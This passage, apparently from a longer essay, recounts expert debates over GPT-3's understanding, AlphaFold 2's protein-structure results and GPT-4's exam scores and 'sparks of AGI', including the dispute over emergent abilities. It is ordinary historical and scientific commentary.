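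The gap between a good model and a person then consists of rare mistakes, such as predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer or treating a dead character as alive. Each mistake hardly affects the score. In a sentence about Janelle and her ice cream, a model that always picks the right pronoun beats one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character. But to remove all such mistakes, a model would have to learn about causes, logic and people's intentions. Gwern asked how anyone could say that a model did not understand if it predicted text as well as a person does.

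The scaling hypothesis is that simple networks will acquire abilities like these once they are large enough and have enough varied data to learn from. Gwern had long thought this sounded too much like magic, because nothing guaranteed that the existing text and computers would be enough. GPT-3 persuaded him that it could work in practice. He also attacked the experts who had dismissed the idea, saying they had no model of how AI progresses and learned nothing from failed predictions. That charge is too sweeping, since GPT-3 had just surprised him as well.

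nostalgebraist accepted most of this argument, and in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021) identified exactly where the two of them parted. A perfect predictor of text would indeed have a large share of human abilities. The question is how much bigger a model must get before it becomes noticeably smarter. If the answer is ten times, companies will soon build one. If the answer is a 1 followed by a hundred zeros, the hypothesis may be true but it has no practical importance.

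Some evidence supported the pessimistic answer. On most tasks in OpenAI's paper, GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller. The comparison was uneven because BERT-Large had been given more examples. Still, nostalgebraist concluded that either GPT-3 was far more capable than its prompts had revealed, or an enormous increase in size had improved performance very little.

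### Philosophers, an octopus and an aeroplane

*Philosophers On GPT-3*, by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues, collected nine short essays on the philosophy site Daily Nous that summer. David Chalmers agreed with nostalgebraist that GPT-3 contained no major new technology, but he called it "one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced". Its range impressed him. It could write simple programs, play chess and Go (not very well), and solve letter puzzles that a fellow student of his had once spent years writing a program to solve. He saw hints of general intelligence and "a potential mindless path" to AGI, which he thought was probably still decades away, though getting closer.

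Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI, gave GPT-3 a task in a language she had invented, and it worked out the rule. She had begun to doubt that anyone could cleanly separate applying a pattern to something new from recombining old material. Carlos Montemayor thought real communication depends on attending to a shared environment, which GPT-3 could not do. Annette Zimmermann was more concerned that the model was already reproducing racial and gender bias from its training text.

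Two objections from this period became standard. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. The octopus can pass for one of the islanders in small talk, but it can't help when the other asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, because it has never encountered a bear or a stick. In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called such a system a "stochastic parrot", meaning that it stitches together bits of language by probability without reference to what they mean. Much of their paper was about what should be done. They warned of the environmental harm from large models and of biased training text that nobody had checked, and urged researchers to weigh these problems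 before building bigger models.

Like Baillie's objection to AlphaGo, the claim about meaning is mostly a matter of principle. A higher score cannot refute it, although a model that gave good advice about bears would make the octopus thought experiment less persuasive.

In a Facebook post in October 2020, LeCun compared scaling up language models to building high-altitude aeroplanes to reach the Moon. The aeroplanes might set altitude records, he argued, but reaching the Moon requires a different approach. Gwern had meanwhile used LeCun's cake analogy against him, saying that with GPT-3 the cake was finally rising.

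OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted that "the hype is way too much", as Synced's *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* reported. He called GPT-3 a very early glimpse of how AI would change the world, and did not claim that it was close to AGI. Both sceptics and enthusiasts could agree with him, because he played down GPT-3 while still expecting a great deal from AI.

### Cranberry juice and grape juice

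Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the best-known tests that August. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3's continuation began, "You are now dead." In its continuation of another prompt, a lawyer with stained trousers wears a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that the model learns how words go together but nothing about the world, and that more data would make it more fluent but not trustworthy.

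Marcus and Davis (2020) published all their results separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, but called these numbers "essentially meaningless" because of how they had chosen the prompts. They had designed the prompts to be hard and had first tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably and did not record how many there were. It is therefore impossible to tell from the tally whether the model would have failed on most everyday questions or on very few.

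Some of the grading is also debatable. In one prompt, a diner tries to drink cold soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 had the diner ask a neighbour to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant, but the prompt was hardly realistic either.

Enthusiasts, by contrast, selected GPT-3's successes. They shared computer code, poems and interviews it had written, usually without the attempts that went wrong. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Columbia University, posted a striking reply that GPT-3 had written to the Daily Nous essays. He explained that he had rejected some sentences as the model wrote and then shown only the two most interesting complete replies.

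Selecting examples weakens some claims less than others. One good answer is some evidence that a model can do a task, and one absurd answer is enough to show that it is unreliable. When Marcus and Davis reworded the juice problem as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". An optimist would say that GPT-3 had the knowledge all along. Marcus and Davis replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. Both points are right, because a model can be capable of a task even if users can't depend on it to do the task. But Marcus and Davis also claimed that GPT-3 had learned only correlations between words, which does not follow from a list of mistakes.

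nostalgebraist later added a complication. A language model's training rewards it for guessing how a text will continue, and people write plenty of texts that are silly or wrong. A bad answer may therefore show that the model lacks some knowledge, or only that it has misjudged what kind of text it is continuing.

### Who could run the tests

Anyone could replay AlphaGo's games, but OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and gave selected users access through a private trial. Marcus repeatedly asked for access and didn't get it, though journalists did. He and Davis had to send their prompts to a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran them as a favour. They said this limited them to fewer examples than they wanted, and accused OpenAI of a serious breach of scientific ethics.

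Other people made do with the game AI Dungeon, often without knowing which model or settings they were using. Millière said that a serious assessment needed direct access to GPT-3, which most researchers could not get, as well as many trials of each task and no selection of results. Much of the public argument in 2020 was therefore based on small samples, some of which came from AI Dungeon.

Better access to GPT-3 improved the evidence but did not bring experts to agreement. By June 2022 the public could use an improved version, and for *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), Davis and Marcus ran 80 of their examples themselves. They counted 50% as successes, against 45% in 2020. The answers were less bizarre and the errors subtler, but Davis and Marcus saw only slight improvement by their strict standard. The new version also failed an arithmetic problem about frogs on a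 log that the old version had answered correctly.

### What language researchers believed

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language, in May and June 2022 for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. The results cover only these 327, about 5% of the 6,323 people who met that requirement. Each respondent gave an opinion and then guessed how many colleagues would agree.

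| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| A model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem this century | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |

Two years after GPT-3, specialists in its field were split almost evenly on whether language models could understand language. "Understand" was deliberately left undefined in the survey, so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means. Americans were also overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the field's professional association. Among Americans, 61% agreed with the statement, compared with 31% of Europeans, so a more representative sample might have leaned towards no.

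Respondents came close to a consensus against a strong version of Gwern's view on scaling. Yet they thought nearly half their colleagues held that view, almost three times the true share and the largest such error in the survey. A sceptic about scale could easily have felt outnumbered while belonging to a large majority. This fits Grace's suggestion that a dislike of standing out can keep doubters, as well as worriers, from speaking up.

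The survey found little of the hidden agreement about AGI that Yudkowsky's account would suggest. Respondents were split on whether recent work was a significant step towards AGI (57% thought it was), and they correctly guessed that the field was divided. While 36% thought it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war, 41% wanted governments to regulate the field's systems. Respondents also had a fairly accurate picture of the disagreement about regulation.

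### How the predictions fared

Later models stopped making these particular mistakes. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* that larger models would fix them. A user then gave GPT-4 fifteen of Marcus's old problems, and it solved them all, according to *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023). Commenters pointed out that the problems were online by then and might have been in the training data, though GPT-4 also solved a few reworded versions.

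Marcus had never said that every later model would fail on these exact prompts. He offered to bet that, with free access to GPT-4, he and Davis would need only a day to find many new failures of physical and causal reasoning. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander declined the bet because he also expected them to succeed, though he and Marcus disagreed about the future of AI.

Marcus has kept his position. He later said his main claim in 2022 was that more training data alone would not cure invented facts and faulty reasoning. This is hard to test with later models, because companies have also trained them to reason step by step and connected them to tools that run code. Researchers still list some of the weaknesses he named. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), for example, includes physical common sense. However, such a list doesn't show how often the best models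 fail. The claim that language models learn only correlations between words also looks much weaker now that they prove new theorems.

nostalgebraist predicted in 2021 that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. The proofs of 2026 refute the second part, and it is hard to see how the first survives them. nostalgebraist had already stopped fully endorsing the post by the time it appeared. The psychologist Steven Pinker also moved a little. In *Will future deep learning models with more parameters*, he admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, but denied that this put them on a path to omniscience. He added that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or write legal briefs, and people now use its successors for both.

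Gwern was right that larger models would keep improving, but wrong about how people would react. In 2020, he wrote that GPT-3 was unlikely to change many organisations' research plans, let alone start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he still expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. In notes added in 2025, he calls this his most important wrong prediction. ChatGPT set off the race when OpenAI released it in November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3. He describes it as a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page.

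## AlphaFold and protein structure, 2020

AlphaFold is the strongest case for the idea that a dramatic enough result will bring experts to agreement. In November 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins so accurately that most specialists quickly accepted that it had solved a problem the field had worked on for half a century.

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids, known as the sequence, quickly and cheaply, but measuring the shape is much harder. In the main method, X-ray crystallography, they grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and work out where the atoms are from how the rays scatter. This can take years, and Fortune (2021) reported that experimenters had definitively determined structures for only 17% of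 human proteins. Because the sequence normally fixes the shape, a computer should in principle be able to work out the shape from the sequence.

### A blind test every two years

In the 1980s and 1990s researchers published many programs that supposedly predicted protein structures, but the programs tended to fail when other people tried them on new proteins. Some of the successes may have been what *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) calls "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the answer. In 1994 a group led by John Moult, a computational biologist at the University of Maryland, started the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), a contest held every two years to find out which methods worked.

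CASP is a blind test in which teams predict protein shapes that have not yet been published. Experimenters who have measured a protein's shape, or are about to, give the organisers its sequence. Teams usually have three weeks to send back a prediction, while programs that run without human help get 72 hours. Independent assessors, who know each team only by a number, then compare the predictions with the measured shapes. In 2020, 97 groups from 19 countries took part.

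The main score, the GDT (global distance test), runs from 0 to 100. A computer lays the predicted shape over the measured one and takes one carbon atom from each amino acid. It calculates the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, then averages the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom.) If 40% of the atoms are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and 100% within 8, the score is 75.

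A score of about 20 is no better than random, and a score of about 50 means the overall fold is right. Measured shapes also contain errors, so even a perfect prediction would rarely score 100. The organisers treat scores above about 90 as competitive with experiment, whereas Lupas and colleagues set the threshold at 95.

Predictions for the hardest proteins were essentially random in 1994. Progress largely stopped between 2002 and 2016, when the best scores on these proteins were around 40. The best scores rose to just over 60 in 2018, when DeepMind entered for the first time and won, and to about 85 in 2020.

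AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all the proteins in the 2020 contest. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021), the organisers' own account, reports that about two-thirds of the 96 targets reached a score above 90. Another team did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets. On moderately difficult proteins, AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, while the best of the other teams typically scored 75. CASP ranks teams by adding up how far each stands above the average on each protein. AlphaFold 2 got 244.0 on this measure. The runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington, got 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

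### How the program works

Earlier programs used evolutionary clues to predict a protein's shape. Related proteins in different species fold into nearly the same shape even when their sequences differ greatly. If a change at one place in the chain tends to come with a change at another, the two places probably touch in the folded protein. With enough of these pairs, a program can work out the whole fold.

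The first AlphaFold used a neural network to estimate distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate step then built a shape to fit them. AlphaFold 2 is a single network that takes in the sequences and outputs positions in space, so training can adjust every part of it to improve the final shape. It processes the related sequences many times, using its current estimate of the shape to weight them, and then refines the positions directly. It also estimates its own error for each amino acid, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found these estimates impressively accurate.

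### Half an hour after ten years

The assessors noticed something odd before they officially knew whose predictions they were reading. At a meeting in August 2020, one of them, Nick Grishin, said that group 427 either was close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated. Another assessor, Andrei Lupas, an evolutionary biologist at the Max Planck Institute for Developmental Biology, could test this with X-ray data for a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to work out for almost ten years. Nobody knew the structure, so the group could not have copied it. Crystallographers often need a good initial guess at a protein's shape to turn such data into a structure. Using group 427's model as that guess, Lupas's team solved the structure in half an hour.

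Group 427 was AlphaFold 2. Scientific American's *DeepMind’s AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures* reported that when the conference opened on 30 November, Moult said "in some sense the problem is solved" and Lupas said AlphaFold 2 would "change everything". Moult repeated in his closing remarks that it had largely solved the problem. Quanta Magazine's *How AI Revolutionized Protein Science, but Didn’t End It* (2024) quotes a recollection that "a lot of people were in denial", but within six months Lupas and colleagues were describing a consensus that the problem was solved for single protein chains.

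Several specialists also said openly that they had been wrong. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who competed in the contest, had published a forecast in 2018 that implied median scores between 70 and 90 by 2022. He had privately expected scores above 90 on most proteins only in the late 2020s. When some people on Twitter credited him with predicting the result, AlQuraishi (2020) replied in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that he "most certainly had not". The organisers had assumed since 2008 that this accuracy would require simulating the physics of atoms, and they now wrote that this assumption seemed incorrect.

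AlQuraishi also noticed that agreement was strongest among the people closest to the problem, even though AlphaFold 2 had made part of their own research obsolete. Judging by Twitter, reactions were more mixed in fields further away. The specialists had good reason to look for flaws, so their agreement was probably sincere. They also knew the test well and had trusted it for years. However, Lupas and AlQuraishi were reporting their impressions of colleagues, not the results of a poll.

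### Copies, a database and a Nobel Prize

At first, outsiders could not check the program itself. AlQuraishi complained that DeepMind's conference talk contained almost no detail and fell short of academic standards. By autumn 2021, DeepMind had published a full description of the method and released much of the code. By then, Baker's group had also reported similar accuracy with its own program.

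In July 2021 DeepMind put predictions for almost all human proteins into a free database. The company had very high confidence in 36% of them and at least some confidence in 58%, according to Fortune. A year later the database covered nearly every protein known to science, according to EMBL's *AlphaFold predicts structure of almost every catalogued protein known to science*, and more than half a million researchers had used it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, and John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Baker received the other half for designing new proteins.

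The prize shows how highly chemists rate the work, but the copies and daily use are better evidence that the result was real. If the program had merely been lucky with the 2020 proteins, many of those half a million people would have got poor results from it.

### Was "solved" the right word?

AlQuraishi counted at least five different problems that people called "protein folding": predicting the shape of one section of a protein, the shape of a whole protein, the shape of several proteins bound together, all the main shapes that one protein can take, or the process by which the chain folds up. He thought AlphaFold 2 had solved the whole-protein problem for ordinary proteins. Most of the others had become engineering problems, in his view, because researchers now knew that they could be solved and roughly how. He stood by the word "solution", but partly wished that nobody had used it, since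 it had only made people angry.

Stephen Curry, a structural biologist at Imperial College London, admired the advance but objected to the word "solved". He pointed out that only two-thirds of the predictions were as accurate as experimental results, and that the program had learned from known structures, so it might do worse on proteins with unfamiliar folds. He also said that scientists should not judge a result by a press release.

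His second worry was reasonable but turned out mostly unfounded. Of the proteins with no detectable relatives of known structure, 75% still scored 80 or more. Some of the remaining gap may come from experimental errors, because the hardest proteins tend to have the poorest measurements.

Experts now have little left to argue about on single proteins. The best scores in the 2024 contest barely improved on those of 2022, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 in between. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think that for most proteins the predictions already agree with the measurements as closely as errors in the measurements allow. Most of the weaker predictions are for very large proteins. In 2026 it emerged that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Moult told Randolph, in *Why Google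 DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that this was not surprising: "They did it. What's the next mission?"

### Predicting a shape and explaining how it forms

Derek Lowe, a chemist who has spent his career in drug research, made a different objection in Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*. He wrote that AlphaFold recognises familiar coils, loops and sheets and assembles them into structures that are usually right, but that this has not suddenly improved our understanding of why proteins fold as they do.

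A prediction gives a protein's final shape, while an explanation of folding would also describe the steps by which a loose chain reaches that shape and the forces that drive them. Someone could have a program that predicts shapes perfectly and still know almost nothing about how proteins fold, just as people can learn from experience which clouds bring rain without knowing any physics.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues replied to part of this. They argued that the program must be doing more than matching patterns, because the possible arrangements of atoms vastly outnumber the examples it was trained on. But they did not think it had learned physics in the ordinary sense either, because it correctly placed the parts of two proteins that bind a zinc atom even though the zinc was missing from the calculation. They also doubted that a protein needs a special route to its final shape, since the fall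 in its energy as it folds is enough to guide it.

Lupas and colleagues thought it was a matter of semantics whether the problem could be called solved before folding was understood, but they agreed that AlphaFold 2 could not show how a protein reaches its final shape. AlQuraishi said that the folding process was still a scientific problem that might take 5 years or 100 to solve. Lowe's point therefore stands, and higher CASP scores cannot settle it, because CASP entries are graded on structures and not explanations. However, the contest has begun to include questions about proteins that move.

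### Proteins that move, and proteins in groups

Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and others have parts that never settle into a single shape. Lowe asked what a program that looks for similarities to known structures could do when there is no structure to find. He noted that some of these disordered proteins seem to need their disorder to function.

Five years later, predicting multiple shapes was still a serious weakness. The 2024 contest included ten targets with more than one distinct shape, and the assessors counted five partial successes. Teams accurately modelled a previously unknown shape for only one target, and the structures of that target's distant relatives were already on record. In another test, teams had to describe the range of positions a short flexible link within a protein could take. None of the 35 entries came close to matching both kinds of experimental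 data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the state of the art for multiple shapes "still very poor".

Progress has been better on complexes, which are groups of proteins that bind together. AlphaFold 2 was not designed to predict them in 2020, and both Curry and Lupas listed them among the things it could not do. AlQuraishi predicted that extending the method to complexes would be easier than the original breakthrough. Accuracy rose sharply in the 2022 contest, after teams had adapted AlphaFold's methods. By 2024 a typical prediction scored about 0.8 out of 1 for identifying which amino acids touch where two proteins meet. That is probably still short of experimental accuracy, and antibodies attached to their targets remain especially difficult to predict.

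Other laboratories now do much of this work. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin won several categories at the 2026 contest, which ended in Rome in November. These included single proteins and complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best result.

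### What it did for drugs

Some headlines in 2020 and 2021 promised a revolution in medicine. Curry replied that the predictions were not precise enough for drug design. Their average error was 1.6 ångströms, and he thought drug designers need to know where atoms are to within about 0.3. Lowe thought that even perfect structures would change little, because drug projects are very rarely held up by not knowing a protein's shape. Chemists make a compound, test it on proteins or living cells, and change it according to the results. About 85% of drugs that reach clinical trials fail, and he blamed this on choosing the wrong protein to target or on unforeseen effects, which a structure by itself does not help prevent.

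Enthusiasts and critics mostly agreed about what AlphaFold 2 meant for drug discovery. AlQuraishi wrote that it would probably not change drug discovery in the short term, since most of the cost comes later in the process. Mullard (2022) wrote in *What does AlphaFold mean for drug discovery?* that "For now" the implications were "more incremental".

Precision has since improved. In 2024, CASP tested how well programs could place small, drug-like molecules on a protein, using data from two drug companies. AlphaFold 3 had a median error of just over 1 ångström. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggested 1 ångström as a realistic standard for working chemists, and about half of AlphaFold 3's answers met that standard. But most of these molecules resembled ones with known structures, and another study found that accuracy drops sharply for molecules that don't.

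Chemists also want to know how tightly a molecule binds, and the programs predicted this badly. Their rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.42 with the true order, which means they put about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the teams the measured structures did not help. This supports Lowe, since knowing the exact shape did not let the teams predict binding strength well, which is more useful to know.

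DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs has signed deals with Johnson & Johnson, Eli Lilly and Novartis that could be worth billions of pounds. In 2026 Scientific American reported that clinical trials of Isomorphic's own drugs were still "on the horizon", so Lowe's argument about failure in trials has not yet been properly tested. Shaywitz (2026) writes in *AI in Drug R&D* that much of the early discussion of AI in the drug industry was between advocates who expected it to transform research and cynics who expected another disappointment. Shaywitz thinks a clearer picture of what AI does well is now beginning to emerge.

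### Did anyone change their mind about AGI?

There is little evidence that AlphaFold changed anyone's view of AGI or of AI risk. Hassabis called it the most significant thing DeepMind had done "in terms of real-world impact", which is a claim about its usefulness. According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, leading AI researchers outside the company also praised it, including Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, but their praise is not evidence that either of them revised a timeline for AGI.

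Lupas and colleagues came closest to drawing a general lesson. They suspected that the problem had been too hard for the human mind, and that the program succeeded partly because its training removed human bias. They wrote that people would have to get used to machines with abilities beyond their own, as chess players already had. They gave no date for AGI and made no judgement about danger. The organisers' advice was about research funding. They thought the other teams together probably had far more people and computing power than DeepMind, but had divided them among small competing groups.

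None of these statements compares an AGI forecast made before the contest with one made after it. But this is poor evidence that opinions stayed the same, because reporters and journal editors were asking about proteins.

The result could support different views of AGI. Hanson could reasonably count AlphaFold 2 as another specialised tool, because it did one job, its designers built some facts about protein geometry into it, and it learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring. But attention, the technique it uses to decide which sequences matter, came from research on language and is also central to GPT-3. Yudkowsky could reply that a fairly general method had overtaken a field of specialists on its second attempt.

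## GPT-4, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT made language models famous. OpenAI chose the tests itself and published the scores at launch, whereas AlphaFold had been evaluated in an independent contest.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on a range of tests, many of them exams designed for people. The percentiles give the approximate share of human candidates who scored lower than the model.

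| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for US lawyers | 298 out of 400 (90th percentile) | 213 (10th) |
| LSAT, for law school applicants | 163 (88th) | 149 (40th) |
| GRE Verbal, for graduate school applicants | 169 out of 170 (99th) | 154 (63rd) |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 87 out of 150 (99th or higher) | 43 (31st to 33rd) |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 2 out of 5 (8th to 22nd) | 2 (8th to 22nd) |
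| Codeforces programming contests | 392 (below 5th) | 260 (below 5th) |

GPT-4 also answered 86.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, up from 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It outscored nearly all the biology students but did badly in English literature, and on one school mathematics contest it scored lower than GPT-3.5. OpenAI warned that GPT-4 still made up facts. The company did not disclose the model's size, training data or training method, citing competition and safety.

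### Had it seen the questions?

OpenAI said that a minority of the exam questions were in GPT-4's training data. To find them, it searched the data for three random 50-character strings from each question. It then scored each exam with and without the matching questions and reported the lower result.

*GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay published soon after the release, calls this check "superficial and sloppy" because it would miss a question whose names and numbers had been changed. The essay's best evidence of memorisation comes from Codeforces, where the programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. In a further test, GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021, regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September of that year but none posted after 12 September.

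OpenAI's own Codeforces test used recent problems, so GPT-4's low score on it was a fair measure. For the other exams, outsiders could not sort the questions by date or see the training data, so they could not tell how much memorization had helped. The bar exam was probably less affected than most, since its multiple-choice questions came from a set that the examiners sell.

The bar exam result had a different problem, which was the group GPT-4 was compared with. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* traces the 90th percentile to a chart for the February sitting in Illinois, when most candidates are people who failed in July. It estimates that GPT-4 was at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates overall, and at about the 42nd on the essays. Among those who passed, GPT-4 was a little below the middle. These estimates assume that human scores follow a bell curve. On the same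 assumptions, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so GPT-4 was still about 60 percentile points higher.

### Is a bar exam a fair test of a machine?

The linguist Emily Bender, one of the critics of GPT-3, argued that exams for people lack "construct validity" when a machine takes them, meaning they no longer measure the ability they are supposed to. A bar exam covers only a small sample of what a lawyer does. It works for people because someone who can answer the questions can usually do many other things the examiners never check.

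Some of GPT-4's greatest admirers agreed. Sébastien Bubeck, who led a group at Microsoft that studied the model, said it had beaten every human who took one site's mock interview for Amazon programmers. But on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023), he called it "a little bit misleading" to conclude that Amazon could hire it. Interviewers don't check whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because all healthy people do, but GPT-4 did not.

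Bar exams also reward knowledge of the subject, which is what language models are best at. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* recommends studying professionals who use the tools in their work instead. The exam scores were still some evidence of progress, because GPT-3.5 was also trained on an enormous amount of text and did much worse.

### A unicorn and nine eggs

Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and Bubeck's group had access to GPT-4 months before the public. In March 2023 they published a 155-page paper, *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which called GPT-4 an early and incomplete form of AGI. They thought the usual benchmarks could not test GPT-4 because it might have been trained on all of them. It could even reproduce a code hidden in the files of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, to detect models trained on those files.

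So the group invented strange tasks. Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code, because he was fairly sure nobody had put such a drawing online. It drew a crude animal with a horn, a tail and legs. When the researchers deleted the code for the horn and asked for a unicorn again, GPT-4 put the horn back. They also asked it how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail, and it suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows with the laptop on top.

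Bubeck said he had never thought he would live to see real artificial intelligence, but he also described GPT-4's limits. When he gave it a sum and asked which digit to change to get a different total, it guessed instead of trying the options, then kept defending its guess. He said it also could not discover anything new. He said there would be "just no ambiguity" once a model proved theorems that people could not. AI systems did this in 2026.

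A New York Times article, reprinted by Khaleej Times, reported objections to the paper. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called it an example of companies turning the research paper format into "PR pitches", and noted that its own introduction describes the approach as subjective and informal. The psychologist Alison Gopnik said that people always see human qualities in complicated machines. Outsiders could not repeat the tests because the group had used an early version that Microsoft described as more powerful than the public one.

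Gary Marcus, who had tested GPT-3 with Ernest Davis, asked whether a calculator was also an early and incomplete AGI. In *The Sparks of AGI?*, he added that without knowing what GPT-4 had been trained on, nobody could test whether it coped with new problems. Davis said OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to its training data, so even a new test might work only once.

The repaired horn is good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply copying. But the group chose its examples, so readers cannot tell how often GPT-4 failed at similar tasks. Marcus and Davis's tests of GPT-3 had the same problem. Bubeck said that people recognise intelligence when they see it but struggle to define it, which left sceptics with no definition against which to check the claim in the title.

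### Smooth progress that looks like a jump

Experts were also arguing about whether language models gain abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues, calls an ability emergent if small models do no better than chance and models above a certain size do much better, so nobody could have predicted it from the small ones. For example, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites results on three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If abilities do appear this way, a dangerous one could arrive without warning.

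In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that most of these jumps come from how the models' answers are scored. Suppose six models, each larger than the last, do additions with ten-digit answers, and the chance of getting any one digit right rises steadily with size.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Model 6 |
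|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting each digit right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Average number of correct digits | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 100% |

An answer is right only if all ten digits are, so the chance of a right answer is the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the tenth power (if the errors are independent, which in practice they are not quite). Someone who marks whole answers therefore sees almost no success from the first three models and then a sudden leap, while someone who counts correct digits sees steady progress. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits for the GPT-3 family, the jumps in arithmetic disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities others had reported on BIG-Bench depended on two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

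Wei acknowledged the evidence for this objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, but the dispute continued. Berti and colleagues point out that counting digits is a poor measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2,724 instead of 9,724 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scores models by the probability they assign to the right answer, and still finds that they improve abruptly once their error at predicting text falls below a certain level.

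*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests how both sides could be partly right. When the same small models were trained many times from different random starting points, the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. The odds of learning it rose smoothly with model size, but any single run could still look like a jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

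Part of the disagreement comes from what people need from a model. An accountant can't use a sum with nine correct digits out of ten, so for her the ability arrives suddenly. A researcher who had been counting correct digits would have expected it. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4 supports both views. The company accurately forecast GPT-4's error in predicting text, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast the model's success on many programming problems, but it excluded the 15 hardest and said that some capabilities remained hard to predict.

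### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. They knew the technology about equally well and saw the same models, but only Hinton and Bengio changed their minds.

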